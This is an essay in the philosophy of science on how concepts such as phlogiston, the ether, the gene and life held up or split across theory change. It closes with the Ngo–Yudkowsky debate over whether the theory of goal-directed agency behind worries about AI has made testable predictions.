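Another way to defend phlogiston is to look for what the chemists were unknowingly tracking. Schurz, in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, argues that the word "phlogiston" contributed little to the theory's predictions. The useful concepts were "dephlogistication", the process of losing phlogiston, and "phlogiston-richness". Dephlogistication corresponds to an atom giving electrons to the atom it bonds with, and phlogiston-richness to how readily a substance gives them up.

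*Reconstructing Scientific Theory Change by Means of Frames* (Schurz and Votsis 2014) works through the correspondence between phlogiston theory and modern chemistry one reaction at a time. When iron dissolves in acid, inflammable air (hydrogen) bubbles off. Phlogiston theorists thought this was the iron's own phlogiston escaping, while the calx left behind combined with the acid to make a salt. Chemists now say the hydrogen comes from the acid, and the iron supplies the electrons that turn it into a gas. Phlogiston theory was wrong about the source of the gas, but right that the iron gives something up and that it gives up the same thing when it rusts.

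This explains why Priestley's measurements came out so well, since his "quantity of phlogiston" was in effect a count of electrons. Each molecule of hydrogen supplies two electrons. Each tin atom needs four electrons and each lead atom needs two, and an ounce of tin contains about 1.75 times as many atoms as an ounce of lead. Tin should therefore take about 3.5 times as much hydrogen per ounce as lead, and Priestley's figures give a ratio between 3.5 and 3.8.

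Schurz has a theorem about when to expect such a correspondence. Roughly, the old concept must connect at least two different kinds of situation, so that observations of one allow predictions about the other. Phlogiston theory did this for burning and for dissolving in acid. If a later theory reproduces those predictions using its own theoretical concepts, it must contain a counterpart to the old concept. The theorem doesn't cover a concept that supplies a separate power for every event, because observing one event would then not allow a prediction about another.

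The correspondence holds only in the range where the old theory succeeded, and beyond it one old concept may have two counterparts in the new theory. In Schurz's example, Newton's concept of mass matches both rest mass and relativistic mass in Einstein's theory. These differ by half a per cent at a tenth of the speed of light, but at 87 per cent of the speed of light relativistic mass is twice rest mass. A physicist in 1850 could not have known which of them he meant, and it made no difference at the speeds he could study. This is one way that stretching a concept can go wrong even when the concept has an excellent record.

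Schurz calls the realism he gets from the theorem alone conditional, because it assumes that the newer theory is at least roughly true. And nobody could have matched phlogiston to electrons before the discovery of electrons. *Lost in Innovation* describes how the phlogiston theorists might have saved their theory by saying that a burning substance gives its phlogiston to oxygen and then combines with that oxygen. This would have explained the weight gain and come close to the modern account, but it is much easier to suggest in hindsight.

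### The ether with and without a medium

Fresnel submitted his wave theory of light for a prize from the French Academy in 1818. One of the judges, Siméon Denis Poisson, believed that light consisted of particles. He derived the bright spot in a disc's shadow from Fresnel's equations, and the prediction seemed absurd until another judge, François Arago, tried the experiment and saw the spot.

Light from every point on the edge of the disc travels the same distance to the centre of the shadow, so if light is a wave, the crests from all round the edge arrive together and reinforce one another. This reasoning assumes only that light behaves as a wave and that waves add up. It doesn't depend on the ether's density or stiffness, or even on its existence.

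In 1832 the mathematician William Rowan Hamilton used Fresnel's equations for crystals to predict that a thin ray of light entering certain crystals at exactly the right angle would spread into a hollow cone. Nobody had seen this before, but within months Humphrey Lloyd found it in a piece of aragonite. Fresnel had arrived at the equations by thinking about the springiness of the ether, but Hamilton could make his prediction from the equations alone.

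Fresnel also worked out how much light glass reflects. Suppose that light meets the glass at an angle i and continues inside at an angle r, both measured from the perpendicular. The height of the reflected wave, as a fraction of the incoming one and ignoring its sign, depends on how the light is polarized. For the two directions of polarization it is

sin(i − r) / sin(i + r) and tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

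For ordinary glass, i and r add up to 90 degrees when i is about 56 degrees. The tangent fraction then falls to zero, and the glass reflects none of the light with that polarization. Physicists still use both formulas, which they now derive from Maxwell's theory of electric and magnetic fields. Schurz matches the speed of Fresnel's vibrating ether particles to the strength of Maxwell's field.

The philosopher John Worrall made this his main example in 1989. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* quotes his view that Maxwell's theory kept more of Fresnel's than its correct predictions, but less than its full account of what light is. Worrall wrote that "the continuity is one of form". Fresnel's equations were right, although he was wrong about what was vibrating. On Worrall's view, called structural realism, we can learn from a successful theory how things are related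 but not what they are.

The pattern isn't perfect, because another successful prediction depended partly on the ether itself. Fresnel argued that a moving transparent body carries part of its ether along with it. For water, he predicted that light should gain about 43 per cent of the water's speed. Hippolyte Fizeau tested this in 1851 by sending light through flowing water, and his result roughly agreed. Physicists now get the same figure from relativity, without an ether. But Fresnel's argument needs the ether, since that is what the moving body carries along, and nobody in 1851 had another derivation.

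The ether also did the predicting in its best-known failure. If the Earth moves through a stationary ether at 30 kilometres a second, light should take slightly longer to travel out and back along the direction of motion than across it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light, sent the two halves along paths at right angles, and brought them together again to make a pattern of bright and dark fringes. Turning the apparatus through 90 degrees should have shifted the pattern by

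2Lv² / (λc²) = (2 × 11 m × 10⁻⁸) / (5.5 × 10⁻⁷ m) = 0.4 of a fringe

where L is the length of each path, λ is the wavelength of the light and v²/c² is the square of the Earth's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. They found a shift of less than 0.02 of a fringe, and probably less than 0.01. Nobody could have made this prediction without assuming a medium through which the Earth moves, so the result counted directly against that assumption. It did not count against the wave equations.

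### Working parts and hindsight

Philip Kitcher, another philosopher of science, gave an influential account of such cases in 1993. He separated working posits, which scientists use to solve problems, from idle ones, which they only think must exist for their claims to be true. He counted the ether as idle. Psillos argued similarly that the successful laws of heat didn't depend on caloric being a material fluid. Unlike Kitcher, he thought scientists did use the ether to solve problems, and he claimed that the word "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field all along.

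Kyle Stanford objects that it is easy to pick out the working parts of a theory once we know which parts survived. His chief example in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* (2003) is the ether. Psillos thinks the ether didn't need to be mechanical to play its role in the theory, but nineteenth-century physicists considered this possibility and rejected it. Maxwell ended his treatise on electricity by insisting on a medium. If he could not tell which of his beliefs his theory needed, we may be no better at judging our own. In *No Refuge for Realism* (2002), Stanford asks for a way to recognize idle posits in advance. He argues that Kitcher's standard would make every posit idle, and that the ether and caloric are counterexamples to Psillos's standard.

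In a related objection, Chang (2002) argues in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* that beliefs about a material fluid were central to the caloric theory's successes, and that an idea may survive a change of theory without being true. Carnot's proof and Laplace's theory of gases support the first point better than the speed of sound does. The second point seems clearly right. Scientists might keep an idea because it is convenient, or because nobody has thought of an alternative.

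Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, reply with the example of thermal expansion. Caloric theorists thought that adding heat increased the repulsion inside a body, making it swell. Physicists now think that adding heat makes the molecules move faster and push harder, with the same result. The two accounts share a structure in which more heat means more outward push, and more push means more volume, but this structure is so general that nearly any theory of heat would have it. Votsis and Schurz concede more to Chang on latent heat, admitting that Black had discovered a regularity and that his explanation of it in terms of caloric was ad hoc.

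Vickers (2017) gives a better reply. To answer a historical counterexample, a realist only has to show that the false parts of the old theory didn't deserve belief, without identifying every part that did. For the bright spot, it is enough to point out that Poisson's calculation used no mechanical property of the ether. This makes the realist's job much easier, but it is less help to a forecaster, who has to know which assumptions to trust as well as which to set aside.

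What the scientists themselves believed also matters less than it may seem. Cañas (2025) argues in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement* that historians can settle the dispute about caloric by looking carefully at what Black and Lavoisier wrote about whether heat is material. In a 1783 memoir, Lavoisier and Laplace declined to choose between heat as a fluid and heat as motion. Chang regards Lavoisier's doubts as lip service and notes that caloric takes up the first chapter of Lavoisier's textbook. But Lavoisier could have believed firmly in caloric and still not needed it for a particular result. Similarly, Maxwell was convinced that light must have a medium, but anyone can check whether a given calculation uses one without relying on what he believed.

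### Deleting an assumption

One can check whether a prediction depends on a doubtful assumption by writing out the derivation, deleting the assumption and seeing whether the prediction still follows. This requires no knowledge of later science. Poisson derived the bright spot without believing in light waves or in a medium for them. Lavoisier and Laplace noted in 1783 that their rule for mixing hot and cold bodies held under either theory of heat. Cavendish could see that his chemistry and Lavoisier's led to the same results.

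When the prediction no longer follows without the assumption, the assumption may still be false, as Carnot's was. But we then have no more reason to trust the prediction than the assumption, so the assumption is what to investigate next. A careful reader of Carnot in 1824 could have seen that his whole proof depended on heat never being used up, which Joule's experiments in the 1840s showed to be false.

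We can also delete too many assumptions, because every assumption looks idle once we strip a theory down to a list of its correct predictions. This is Stanford's complaint about Kitcher's standard. We can avoid the problem by replacing a doubtful assumption with the weakest one that would still have led to the prediction before anyone did the experiment. Priestley, for example, could have assumed only that inflammable air does to a calx whatever charcoal does, rather than that it was phlogiston. He would still have expected to get lead from his red lead, but would have had no reason to expect the lead to weigh more.

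## Does the concept name a role or a hidden cause? Gene and life

The fourth test is whether a concept specifies only a role and leaves open what fills it, as the weaker assumption that would have been enough for Priestley does. If "gene" means whatever in an egg or sperm makes offspring differ in ways they can pass on, biologists can be wrong about what that is and still use the word. "Phlogiston" named a particular substance, so chemists could be wrong about much less before they had to give up the word.

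### Johannsen's neutral word

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen coined "gene" in 1909. He shortened it from "pangene", Hugo de Vries's word for a hypothetical particle of heredity, because he wanted a term that didn't depend on anyone's theory. He meant only that "something" in the egg or sperm helps determine a property of the developing organism, according to the translation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*.

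Johannsen's claim that the word was "completely free from any hypothesis" was not quite true. In the same sentence, which *Queer Genes* quotes, he described the determiners as separate and "thereby independent". He took no position on what genes are made of, but he did assume that they behave independently, and by 1909 there was already evidence against this. William Bateson and Reginald Punnett had crossed sweet peas that differed in flower colour and pollen shape. If the two factors were independent, a hybrid's eggs and pollen would carry each of the four combinations 25 per cent of the time. According to *Heredity and Development*, the two parental combinations occurred 43.7 per cent of the time each, and the two new ones 6.3 per cent each.

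Walter Sutton had suggested that factors lie on chromosomes, the threadlike bodies in a cell's nucleus. If so, two factors on one chromosome should always stay together, giving 50 per cent for each parental combination and none of the others. The sweet peas contradicted this too. Thomas Hunt Morgan, who bred fruit flies at Columbia University, offered an explanation in 1911. The two chromosomes of a pair sometimes exchange segments when eggs form, a process called crossing over, so factors on the same chromosome usually stay together but not always.

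Morgan had already changed his mind about where one factor was located. When a white-eyed male turned up among his red-eyed flies, he first supposed that the eye-colour factor was separate from the X chromosome but always travelled with it in males. He used this hypothesis to predict the results of four crosses, and all four predictions were correct. Then he mated white-eyed females with red-eyed males from an unrelated stock, and every daughter had red eyes and every son white. He could explain this only by assuming that all red-eyed males carried a hidden factor for white. Within a year he had placed the factor on the X chromosome itself, which explained all the crosses without that assumption. Although the false hypothesis had led to four correct predictions, he could give it up without needing a new concept of a hereditary factor.

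### Sturtevant's map

If crossovers can happen anywhere along a chromosome, they separate two distant factors more often than two close ones, just as a random cut in a string is more likely to fall between marks that are far apart. In 1911 Alfred Sturtevant, an undergraduate in Morgan's laboratory, realized that he could use this to work out the order of the factors along the chromosome. He went home and spent most of the night on the problem instead of doing his homework (*The Roots of Bioinformatics*).

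He used factors on the X chromosome. A male fly gets his only X from his mother, so his body shows directly what her egg carried. The method works like this:

1. Take a female with the factors for yellow body and vermilion eyes on one X and the normal versions on the other.
2. If no crossover happens between the two factors, a son has both unusual traits or neither.
3. If one crossover happens between them, he has one trait without the other.
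4. Count the flies with one trait only. Sturtevant's figure for this pair was 1,464 out of 4,551, or 32.2 per cent, which he treated as a distance of 32.2 units.

For yellow body and miniature wings the figure was 35.5 per cent. If genes lie along a line, Sturtevant wrote, the distance between vermilion and miniature must be either the difference, 3.3, or the sum, 67.7, "and not any intermediate value". He measured 3.0. Johannsen's "something" did not imply this prediction. It depended on Sturtevant's added assumption that genes lie in a line, and a figure of 20 per cent would have counted heavily against that assumption.

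He published the map in 1913 in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila*. Two of the six factors affected eye colour and never separated, so he gave them a single position, and geneticists soon came to regard them as two forms of one gene. He placed yellow at 0 and added up the shorter distances, which were 1.0 from yellow to white, 29.7 from white to vermilion, 3.0 from vermilion to miniature, and 26.9 from vermilion to rudimentary wings. The five positions were therefore 0, 1.0, 30.7, 33.7 and 57.6. The next table compares distances on the map with the percentages he got by crossing each pair directly.

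| Pair | Distance on the map | Measured directly |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and vermilion | 30.7 | 32.2 |
| White and miniature | 32.7 | 33.7 |
| Yellow and miniature | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| White and rudimentary | 56.6 | 45.2 |
| Yellow and rudimentary | 57.6 | 37.6 |

The map does well up to about 35 units and then fails badly. For yellow and rudimentary, the two outermost factors, it is 20 points too high. Sturtevant's explanation was double crossing over. If two crossovers happen between a pair of factors, the chromosomes swap a piece from the middle and the factors at the ends stay together, so a breeder who follows only those two factors sees no crossover at all. For factors A, B and C in that order,

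AC = AB + BC − 2D

where D is the percentage of flies with a crossover in both intervals. Each such fly adds one to the count for AB and one to the count for BC, but nothing to the count for AC.

A breeder who follows three factors at once can see the double crossovers, so they were not just an excuse of the kind Newton made when he blamed vapours for his error about the speed of sound. Sturtevant followed yellow, white and miniature in 10,495 flies. He found 60 with a crossover only in the first interval, between yellow and white, 3,454 with one only in the second, between white and miniature, and 9 with both. That makes 69 crossovers in the first interval and 3,463 in the second, or 0.66 and 33.00 per cent. Someone who ignored white would have counted only 3,514 crossovers between yellow and miniature, or 33.48 per cent. This is 18 fewer than the sum of the two intervals, because the nine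 double crossovers count once in each interval but go undetected when white is ignored.

To account for the 20 missing points between yellow and rudimentary, about 10 per cent of the flies must have had double crossovers. If crossovers on either side of vermilion were independent, we would expect double crossovers in 30.7 per cent of 26.9 per cent of the flies, or 8.3 per cent. The direct measurement would then be 41.1, so double crossing over explains most of the gap. But independence would have produced about 23 double crossovers among the 10,495 flies instead of 9, so one crossover seems to make another nearby less likely. White is also closer to rudimentary than yellow is, yet its measured percentage is higher. Sturtevant had fewer than 900 flies for each of those two long distances, and he recommended building maps from short ones.

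### Whether genes had to be material

Sturtevant admitted that his distances might not be physical ones. Chromosomes could have weak places that break often, and two factors might look far apart on the map when they were close together. He thought the diagram would still be useful.

In *The Mechanism of Mendelian Heredity* (1915), Morgan, Sturtevant, Hermann Muller and Calvin Bridges argued strongly that chromosomes carry the factors, but they also pointed out that a reader who rejected this could still accept every result in the book. Morgan made the point again in his 1934 Nobel lecture. He said that geneticists did not agree on what genes were, or even on whether they were real, and that at the level of breeding experiments it "does not make the slightest difference" whether the gene is a hypothetical unit or a material particle.

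We can check this by deleting the assumption, as with caloric. Sturtevant's prediction of 3.3 requires only that factors lie in a line and that breaks fall between them, not that the factors sit on chromosomes or are made of a particular chemical. But Morgan's remark applies only to breeding experiments. The chromosome theory also predicted what people would see through a microscope, and those predictions depended on the hidden cause. By 1915 Morgan's group had studied more than 100 factors and found that they fell into four groups, matching the fly's four pairs of chromosomes. Factors in the same group tended to be inherited together. In 1931 Curt Stern bred females whose two X chromosomes looked different. When their daughters' traits indicated a crossover, he found that the chromosomes had also exchanged visible pieces.

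"Gene" was a safe concept because it named a role, but the more ambitious claim about chromosomes was also worth making. Morgan's group kept the concept separate from the claim, so if chromosomes had turned out to be irrelevant, the group could have dropped its chromosome theory and still used its gene maps.

### DNA and Benzer's viruses

Experiments by Oswald Avery and colleagues in 1944, and by Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase in 1952, showed that DNA carries genetic information. As *Progress, Challenges, and Surprises in Annotating the Human Genome* notes, geneticists had been making maps for decades without knowing which molecule was involved. Now that they knew which molecule filled the gene's role, it would have been natural to expect a single exact definition of the gene.

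Seymour Benzer's work on viruses that infect bacteria made this harder. He collected mutants of one virus that could no longer multiply in a certain strain of bacteria. In one experiment, he let two mutants infect the same cell of a different strain, in which both could multiply, and then put their offspring into the first strain. Only a virus with neither defect could grow there, so he could detect even very rare recombinations. In another experiment, he put two mutants into the same cell of the first strain. They multiplied if their defects were in different working units, because each supplied what the other lacked, but not if their defects were in the same unit.

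Benzer's second experiment showed that all the mutations in the region he studied fell into two units of function. His first showed that recombination could separate many sites within each unit. In 1957 he therefore proposed three terms: the cistron for the unit of function, the recon for the smallest unit that recombination can separate, and the muton for the smallest unit that mutation can change. The recon and the muton turned out to be about as small as a single "letter" of DNA, while a cistron has hundreds or thousands of letters.

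According to the usual account, classical geneticists thought a single unit filled all three roles. In *Genes*, Kitcher (1982) considers this too simple. Most classical geneticists, including Muller, did not believe that a mutation changed a whole gene, although some thought recombination never happened inside one.

Later discoveries divided the concept further. In the late 1970s molecular biologists found that many genes are in pieces, separated by stretches that the cell cuts out before it makes a protein. The cell can often join the pieces in more than one way and so make several proteins from one stretch of DNA. Other stretches of DNA produce RNA that has its own function and never leads to a protein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's figure of about 23,000 human genes includes only those that code for proteins.

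Breeders and doctors still use an older concept, in which a gene is an inherited difference that affects the organism's traits. The two concepts can pick out different pieces of DNA. Most people of northern European descent can digest milk as adults because of a change in a single letter of their DNA. In the older sense, that changed letter is the gene for digesting milk. In the molecular sense, the relevant gene is the one for lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. It is about 14,000 letters away and is the same in people who can and can't digest milk. The changed letter lies inside a different gene and keeps the lactase gene switched on after childhood.

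### Predictions about life

Biologists have used the concept of life without a definition for even longer. In the early 1860s Louis Pasteur was trying to refute spontaneous generation, the belief that microbes arise from lifeless matter in a decaying broth. He thought they came from germs carried on dust, so he predicted that boiled broth would stay clear in a flask whose long, bent neck let in air but trapped dust, and that it would spoil if he tipped it into the bend. Both predictions were correct. He also took sealed flasks of boiled broth to places with different amounts of dust in the air, opened them briefly and resealed them. Microbes grew in 8 of the 20 he opened in open country, 5 of 20 on a hill in the Jura, and 1 of 20 beside a glacier in the Alps.

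His opponent Félix Pouchet repeated the last experiment in the Pyrenees with an infusion of hay, and all his flasks spoiled, probably because hay carries bacteria whose spores survive boiling. Nobody understood this until the 1870s. Neither man had to define life to have this dispute, since both could see whether a flask had gone cloudy. Pasteur's results did not cover every condition, and biologists now think that life did arise from lifeless matter on the early Earth, over a far longer time and in very different chemistry.

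In *What Is Life?* (1944) the physicist Erwin Schrödinger asked how something as small as a gene could stay the same for centuries in a warm body, where atoms constantly jostle. He concluded that chemical bonds must hold it together as firmly as a solid. But an ordinary crystal repeats one pattern and can't carry much information, so he reasoned that the hereditary material had to be an "aperiodic crystal", with a structure that doesn't repeat. He used Morse code to show how few symbols it would need, since dots and dashes in groups of up to four give 30 different signals (2 + 4 + 8 + 16). Schrödinger described the gene's role correctly, and DNA fits his description well, but he guessed wrong about what filled that role. He thought the molecule was probably a protein, as leading geneticists did at the time.

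These are good predictions, but "life" contributed little to them. Pasteur's depended on the claim that microbes travel on dust, and Schrödinger's on how stable molecules are and how much information heredity requires. If we delete the word "life" from either argument, the prediction still follows. Both men used the concept of life to choose what to study, but derived their predictions from narrower concepts.

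### Why nobody has defined it

In the 1990s, a panel advising NASA produced the best-known definition of life, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution." The definition has trouble with mules, which are sterile, and with any single animal, because only populations evolve. Older definitions based on feeding and growth also cover fire. In 2011 the biologist Edward Trifonov collected 123 definitions and tried to identify what they had in common.

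The philosopher Carol Cleland and the planetary scientist Christopher Chyba argued in *Defining 'Life'* (2002) that it is too early to define life. They compared the attempt to defining water before anyone had a theory of molecules. People could list water's properties, such as being wet, transparent and good at dissolving things, but alchemists also called strong acids "water", and a list of properties couldn't settle which liquids really were water. Chemists settled it by discovering that water is H₂O, not by analysing the word. Cleland and Chyba thought we need a comparable theory of living systems, which will be hard to develop while all the life we can study descends from a common ancestor and so amounts to a single example.

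Edouard Machery, another philosopher, is more pessimistic. In *Why I Stopped Worrying about the Definition of Life* (2012), he asks whose concept the definition should capture. If it should capture the everyday concept, he thinks the psychological evidence shows that people don't use anything like a definition to sort things into living and non-living. If it should capture a scientific concept, there are several to choose from, because evolutionary biologists, molecular biologists and people who build artificial life are interested in different things. Each group could define its own concept, but the definitions would not cover the same cases, and Machery sees no good way to choose between them.

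Cleland and Chyba's comparison with water works only if life also has one underlying nature to discover. Machery in effect expects "life" to split into several concepts, as "gene" did. Nobody can tell which view is right from a single example of life, but the history of the gene shows that finding the molecule responsible for heredity doesn't guarantee one definition.

People who search for life elsewhere have mostly stopped waiting for a definition of it. In 1976 the two Viking landers added a radioactive nutrient solution to Martian soil to see whether anything would consume it and release radioactive gas. The soil released gas, but much less if it was heated first, as one would expect if the heat had killed something. But another instrument found no convincing trace of organic molecules in the soil, and most scientists concluded that reactive chemicals had produced the gas. A definition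 of life based on metabolism would not have settled the matter, because scientists would still have had to work out whether chemistry without life could give the same result.

In 2021 James Green, then NASA's chief scientist, and several colleagues proposed a seven-level scale for reporting such evidence. A team starts by detecting a signal that life is known to produce. It then rules out contamination, shows that life could produce the signal in that environment, and rules out known non-living sources. The highest levels require a second, independent signal and further observations. No level requires showing that the thing found satisfies a definition of life. Chemists dealt with hot furnaces in a similar way, by looking for methods that would not share a fault. The scale works best for organisms that resemble life on Earth, since that is the only life from which researchers have learned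 which signals to look for.

"Life" is closer to a role concept than "vital force" was, because people recognize living things by what they do, but no single function defines life. Nobody has ever formalized the concept, so it shows that scientists can work for centuries without a definition, provided they agree on the clear cases and use more exact concepts to make predictions. It doesn't support the hope that a useful concept will eventually get a definition.

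### When splitting does harm

The concept of the gene split into different senses, rather than being kept whole or dropped. Splitting is a separate outcome because it can invalidate some of the old conclusions and leave others intact, even though every sense of the word refers to something real.

Sturtevant's map remained valid because he inferred the order of factors from how often they separate, which did not require the unit of recombination to be the unit of function as well. Some of his contemporaries did rely on that assumption. If recombination never happens inside a gene, then two mutations that can recombine must be in different genes, and a geneticist can count genes by counting the places that recombination separates. Applied to Benzer's viruses, this rule would have given many genes in a region with two functional units.

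The same mistake can happen with the ability to digest milk. Suppose a doctor knows that people who inherit a certain gene can digest milk, and that genes work by specifying proteins. She concludes that these people have a different form of lactase. Her conclusion is false, even though each premise is true in one sense of "gene". The first premise is about an inherited difference, and the second is about a stretch of DNA that codes for a protein. She can still predict which children will inherit the ability, because that prediction uses only the first sense. For many other genes, the same reasoning would have led her to a true conclusion. In sickle-cell disease, the inherited difference is in the DNA that codes for the altered protein.

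So when a concept splits, it damages an argument that uses the word in one sense in its premises and another in its conclusion, unless the two senses coincide in the cases at issue. The word "fitness" has caused this problem in evolutionary biology too. Readers can check for it before a precise theory exists by replacing the word at each step with a description of the property that step relies on. AI Impacts did roughly this with "goal-directed" when it asked whether the property customers will pay for is the one that would lead to catastrophe.

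### Kept or dropped?

Philosophers who agree about every fact in such a history can still disagree about whether scientists kept a concept, because they hold different theories of reference, or how words pick things out. On a descriptive theory, a word refers to whatever fits most of what its users believe about it. If nothing fits well enough, the word refers to nothing. On a causal theory, a word refers to whatever its users were in contact with when they introduced it, even if they described it badly. On this theory, ancient astronomers who thought the stars were holes in a dome were still talking about stars.

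Nothing in a cell fits Johannsen's description of genes as determiners that are all separate and independent, so on a strict descriptive theory of reference, there are no genes in his sense. The philosopher Michael Ruse gave weight to the descriptive content of the classical concept and concluded that molecular genetics had replaced that concept. Kitcher holds that molecular genetics refined it, because the early geneticists were referring to pieces of chromosome all along, even those who denied that chromosomes had anything to do with heredity. He doesn't rely on a purely causal theory of reference, since contact with a chromosome can't determine which stretch of it counts as one gene. In his view, scientists sometimes use a word for whatever fits an explicit description and sometimes for whatever natural kind underlies their observations, so the same word can refer to different things on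 different occasions.

A permissive enough causal theory of reference would count almost any discarded scientific term as referring to something real. Chemists introduced "phlogiston" for whatever is responsible for burning, so one could say that they were talking about electrons, or even oxygen, and had merely described it badly.

Stephen Stich faced this problem with beliefs and desires. In the 1980s he had argued that a mature science of the mind might show that they don't exist. By *Deconstructing the Mind* (1996), he had concluded that the argument had a gap, because it assumed that "belief" works as the descriptive theory says. On a causal theory, if our everyday theory of beliefs is badly wrong, we would only have misdescribed them. Stich came to doubt that the right theory of reference could settle such questions, and he suggested that personalities and politics may influence whether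 scientists decide that an old theory's entities were unreal or only misdescribed.

He may overstate how arbitrary these decisions are, since chemists had good reasons to stop talking about phlogiston. But his argument is a reason to be wary of counting how many concepts were kept and how many were dropped. It is easier to settle whether a particular prediction held up, because the genes vermilion and miniature lie about three map units apart whichever theory of reference is right.

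## Does the informal theory of agency predict anything? The Ngo–Yudkowsky debate

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky have debated at length whether the theory behind "goal" and "optimization" has made any predictions as good as Sturtevant's. The theory is informal, though it borrows from a formal one. It holds that a mind able to solve many new problems will act roughly as expected utility theory describes, because such a mind chooses actions by their predicted outcomes.

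### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 Ngo used the name "realism about rationality" for an outlook he found common among people who worry about AI. He explained it by contrasting two useful concepts, momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact equation, p = mv, so a 1,000-kilogram car travelling at 20 metres a second has a momentum of 20,000 kilogram-metres per second, whatever it is made of. Fitness, roughly an organism's tendency to leave descendants, has no such equation in terms of simpler traits, because it depends on nearly everything about the organism and its surroundings. For example, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects people against malaria, which helps them only where there is malaria.

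Realists in Ngo's sense expect intelligence to be like momentum. They find it natural to think that there is one ideal way to make decisions, that an advanced AI will very probably be an agent, and that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no obvious harm. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness. He granted that we predict people well by assuming they have beliefs and goals, but he wasn't sure what happens when we apply this model to a much smarter mind. Stretching the model that far might be like using Newton's physics at very high speeds, which works until the errors become noticeable, or like cavemen using their intuitions about falling rocks to reason about outer space, which would be wrong from the start.

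Abram Demski, a researcher associated with MIRI, replied that he also thought rationality was more like fitness than momentum, but that this hardly affected the case for studying it. He argued that biologists without a theory of evolution should want to invent one, even though fitness is a messy concept.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose bacteria with a certain mutation leave 1 per cent more descendants in each generation than the others. After 1,000 generations, the ratio of mutants to others has grown by a factor of 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, so mutants that started as one in a thousand now make up about 95 per cent of the population. A biologist can measure the 1 per cent advantage by growing the two kinds together, even without being able to derive it from the chemistry of the cell. So a concept can be measurable without having a formula like momentum's.

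Another commenter gave a better reason for caution. Engineers build complicated things in layers, and each layer has to be so reliable that people working on the next one can forget about it. A programmer who adds two numbers doesn't think about logic gates. An imprecise theory supports only conclusions that are one step away, such as the conclusion that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. Errors build up over longer chains of reasoning. If each step in a five-step argument has a 90 per cent chance of holding, given the steps before it, the chance that all five hold is only 59 per cent.

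Demski answered that biologists had built on the concept of fitness, for instance in the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives. He also said that people in computer security gain confidence differently, by finding an argument with few assumptions, each very likely to be true. This second answer is good if the argument about AI is that short, but Barnett and Gillen's version needs several steps to get from success at science to catastrophe.

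Ngo later restated his doubt in a form that Demski's earlier reply does not answer. Some concepts are sound in ordinary cases but stop making sense at the limit. Fitness is a good concept, but he thought "perfect fitness" was not. An organism that lived forever and had unlimited offspring would soon transform the environment that had made it fit. Ngo suspected that "perfect rationality" had the same problem, and that MIRI mostly studied intelligence at that limit. Demski partly agreed, but pointed out that logical induction, one of MIRI's main results, concerns how a reasoner with limited computing power can improve.

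Some concepts still apply at their limits. Nobody can build Carnot's perfect engine, but Kelvin could base a temperature scale on it because the theory specified exactly how it would behave. Expected utility theory also has theorems about perfectly consistent choosers, but we can't learn from them how closely a very capable AI will resemble one.

### The 2021 dialogue

Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the subject in writing in September 2021, with Nate Soares joining in. They started with a forecast Yudkowsky had made in 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, that AI could become far more capable by repeatedly improving itself. Researchers later got powerful systems by training them with much more computing power instead.

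Ngo took this as a sign that powerful abstractions apply less neatly to the real world than their users expect. Yudkowsky replied that his argument about self-improvement had been right, but that something else had happened first. He distinguished a correct argument about the wrong subject from "a wrong argument about the correct subject matter". Ngo answered that a forecast also assumes nothing else will make its central abstraction less relevant, and that if this assumption is false, an argument that includes it is simply incorrect. Yudkowsky agreed and said people should learn to state such assumptions explicitly.

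The same assumption matters to the argument for catastrophe. Even if minds that choose actions by their predicted outcomes are very dangerous, the forecast could fail because AIs of another kind changed the world first. Yudkowsky accepted that another such surprise was possible, but he objected to counting on a particular surprise with particular benefits. He compared this to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball matched.

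Ngo then asked what successful predictions expected utility theory had made, and suggested economics as a possible source. Yudkowsky pointed instead to the Apollo programme, in which people whom evolution had shaped to survive on the savanna went to the Moon. Ngo said he wanted predictions that had come true, not evidence in general. Yudkowsky replied that there were few, because people had already made the theory's deep predictions for shallower reasons.

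Yudkowsky illustrated this with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy activities linked to reproduction. He imagined a sceptic objecting that everyone already knew that, and thought the sceptic was missing how easily the world could have been different, since organisms might have wanted to roll down hills. In the same way, he said, expected utility theory predicts that people will want some things more than others, think some outcomes likelier than others, and act on both. If a regulation stops someone from making money, the theory predicts that they will look for a way round it.

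Ngo agreed that most of a deep theory's predictions would be familiar. But evolutionary theory had also led to new ones, and he expected the same of expected utility theory if it was as deep as Yudkowsky believed. People easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits the facts they already have, and Ngo thought predictions that could fail were about the only reliable protection against this. He found it strange that a theory with such strong implications for things nobody could yet check made so few testable predictions.

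Yudkowsky did make one prediction about AI. He expected that a large network trained until it solves many new problems would tend to assign weights to outcomes and to the possible paths towards them. It would then roughly multiply these weights to decide how to divide limited resources between conflicting plans. This counts as an advance prediction, but it had not yet succeeded in 2021.

Yudkowsky also argued that waiting for better evidence was not a neutral choice, because natural selection and human beings were the only two major examples of general optimization. Anyone forecasting AI had to reason from those two or rely on some other theory without admitting it. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who should work out which way is north and start walking, though less confidently than someone with a map. Ngo replied that having only two examples made it worse that nobody had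 used the theory to predict anything new about either of them. He added that if people were less lost than Yudkowsky thought, the weaknesses of the theory implying they were lost mattered a great deal.

Yudkowsky is right that familiar facts can support a theory, but how much depends on the rival theories. Nobody holds the rival view that organisms live to roll down hills. A more serious rival is the view that a capable mind consists of many learned habits, each useful in its own circumstances, with no general process for weighing outcomes. People would still want some things more than others if that view were true, so the fact that they do gives little reason to prefer Yudkowsky's theory.

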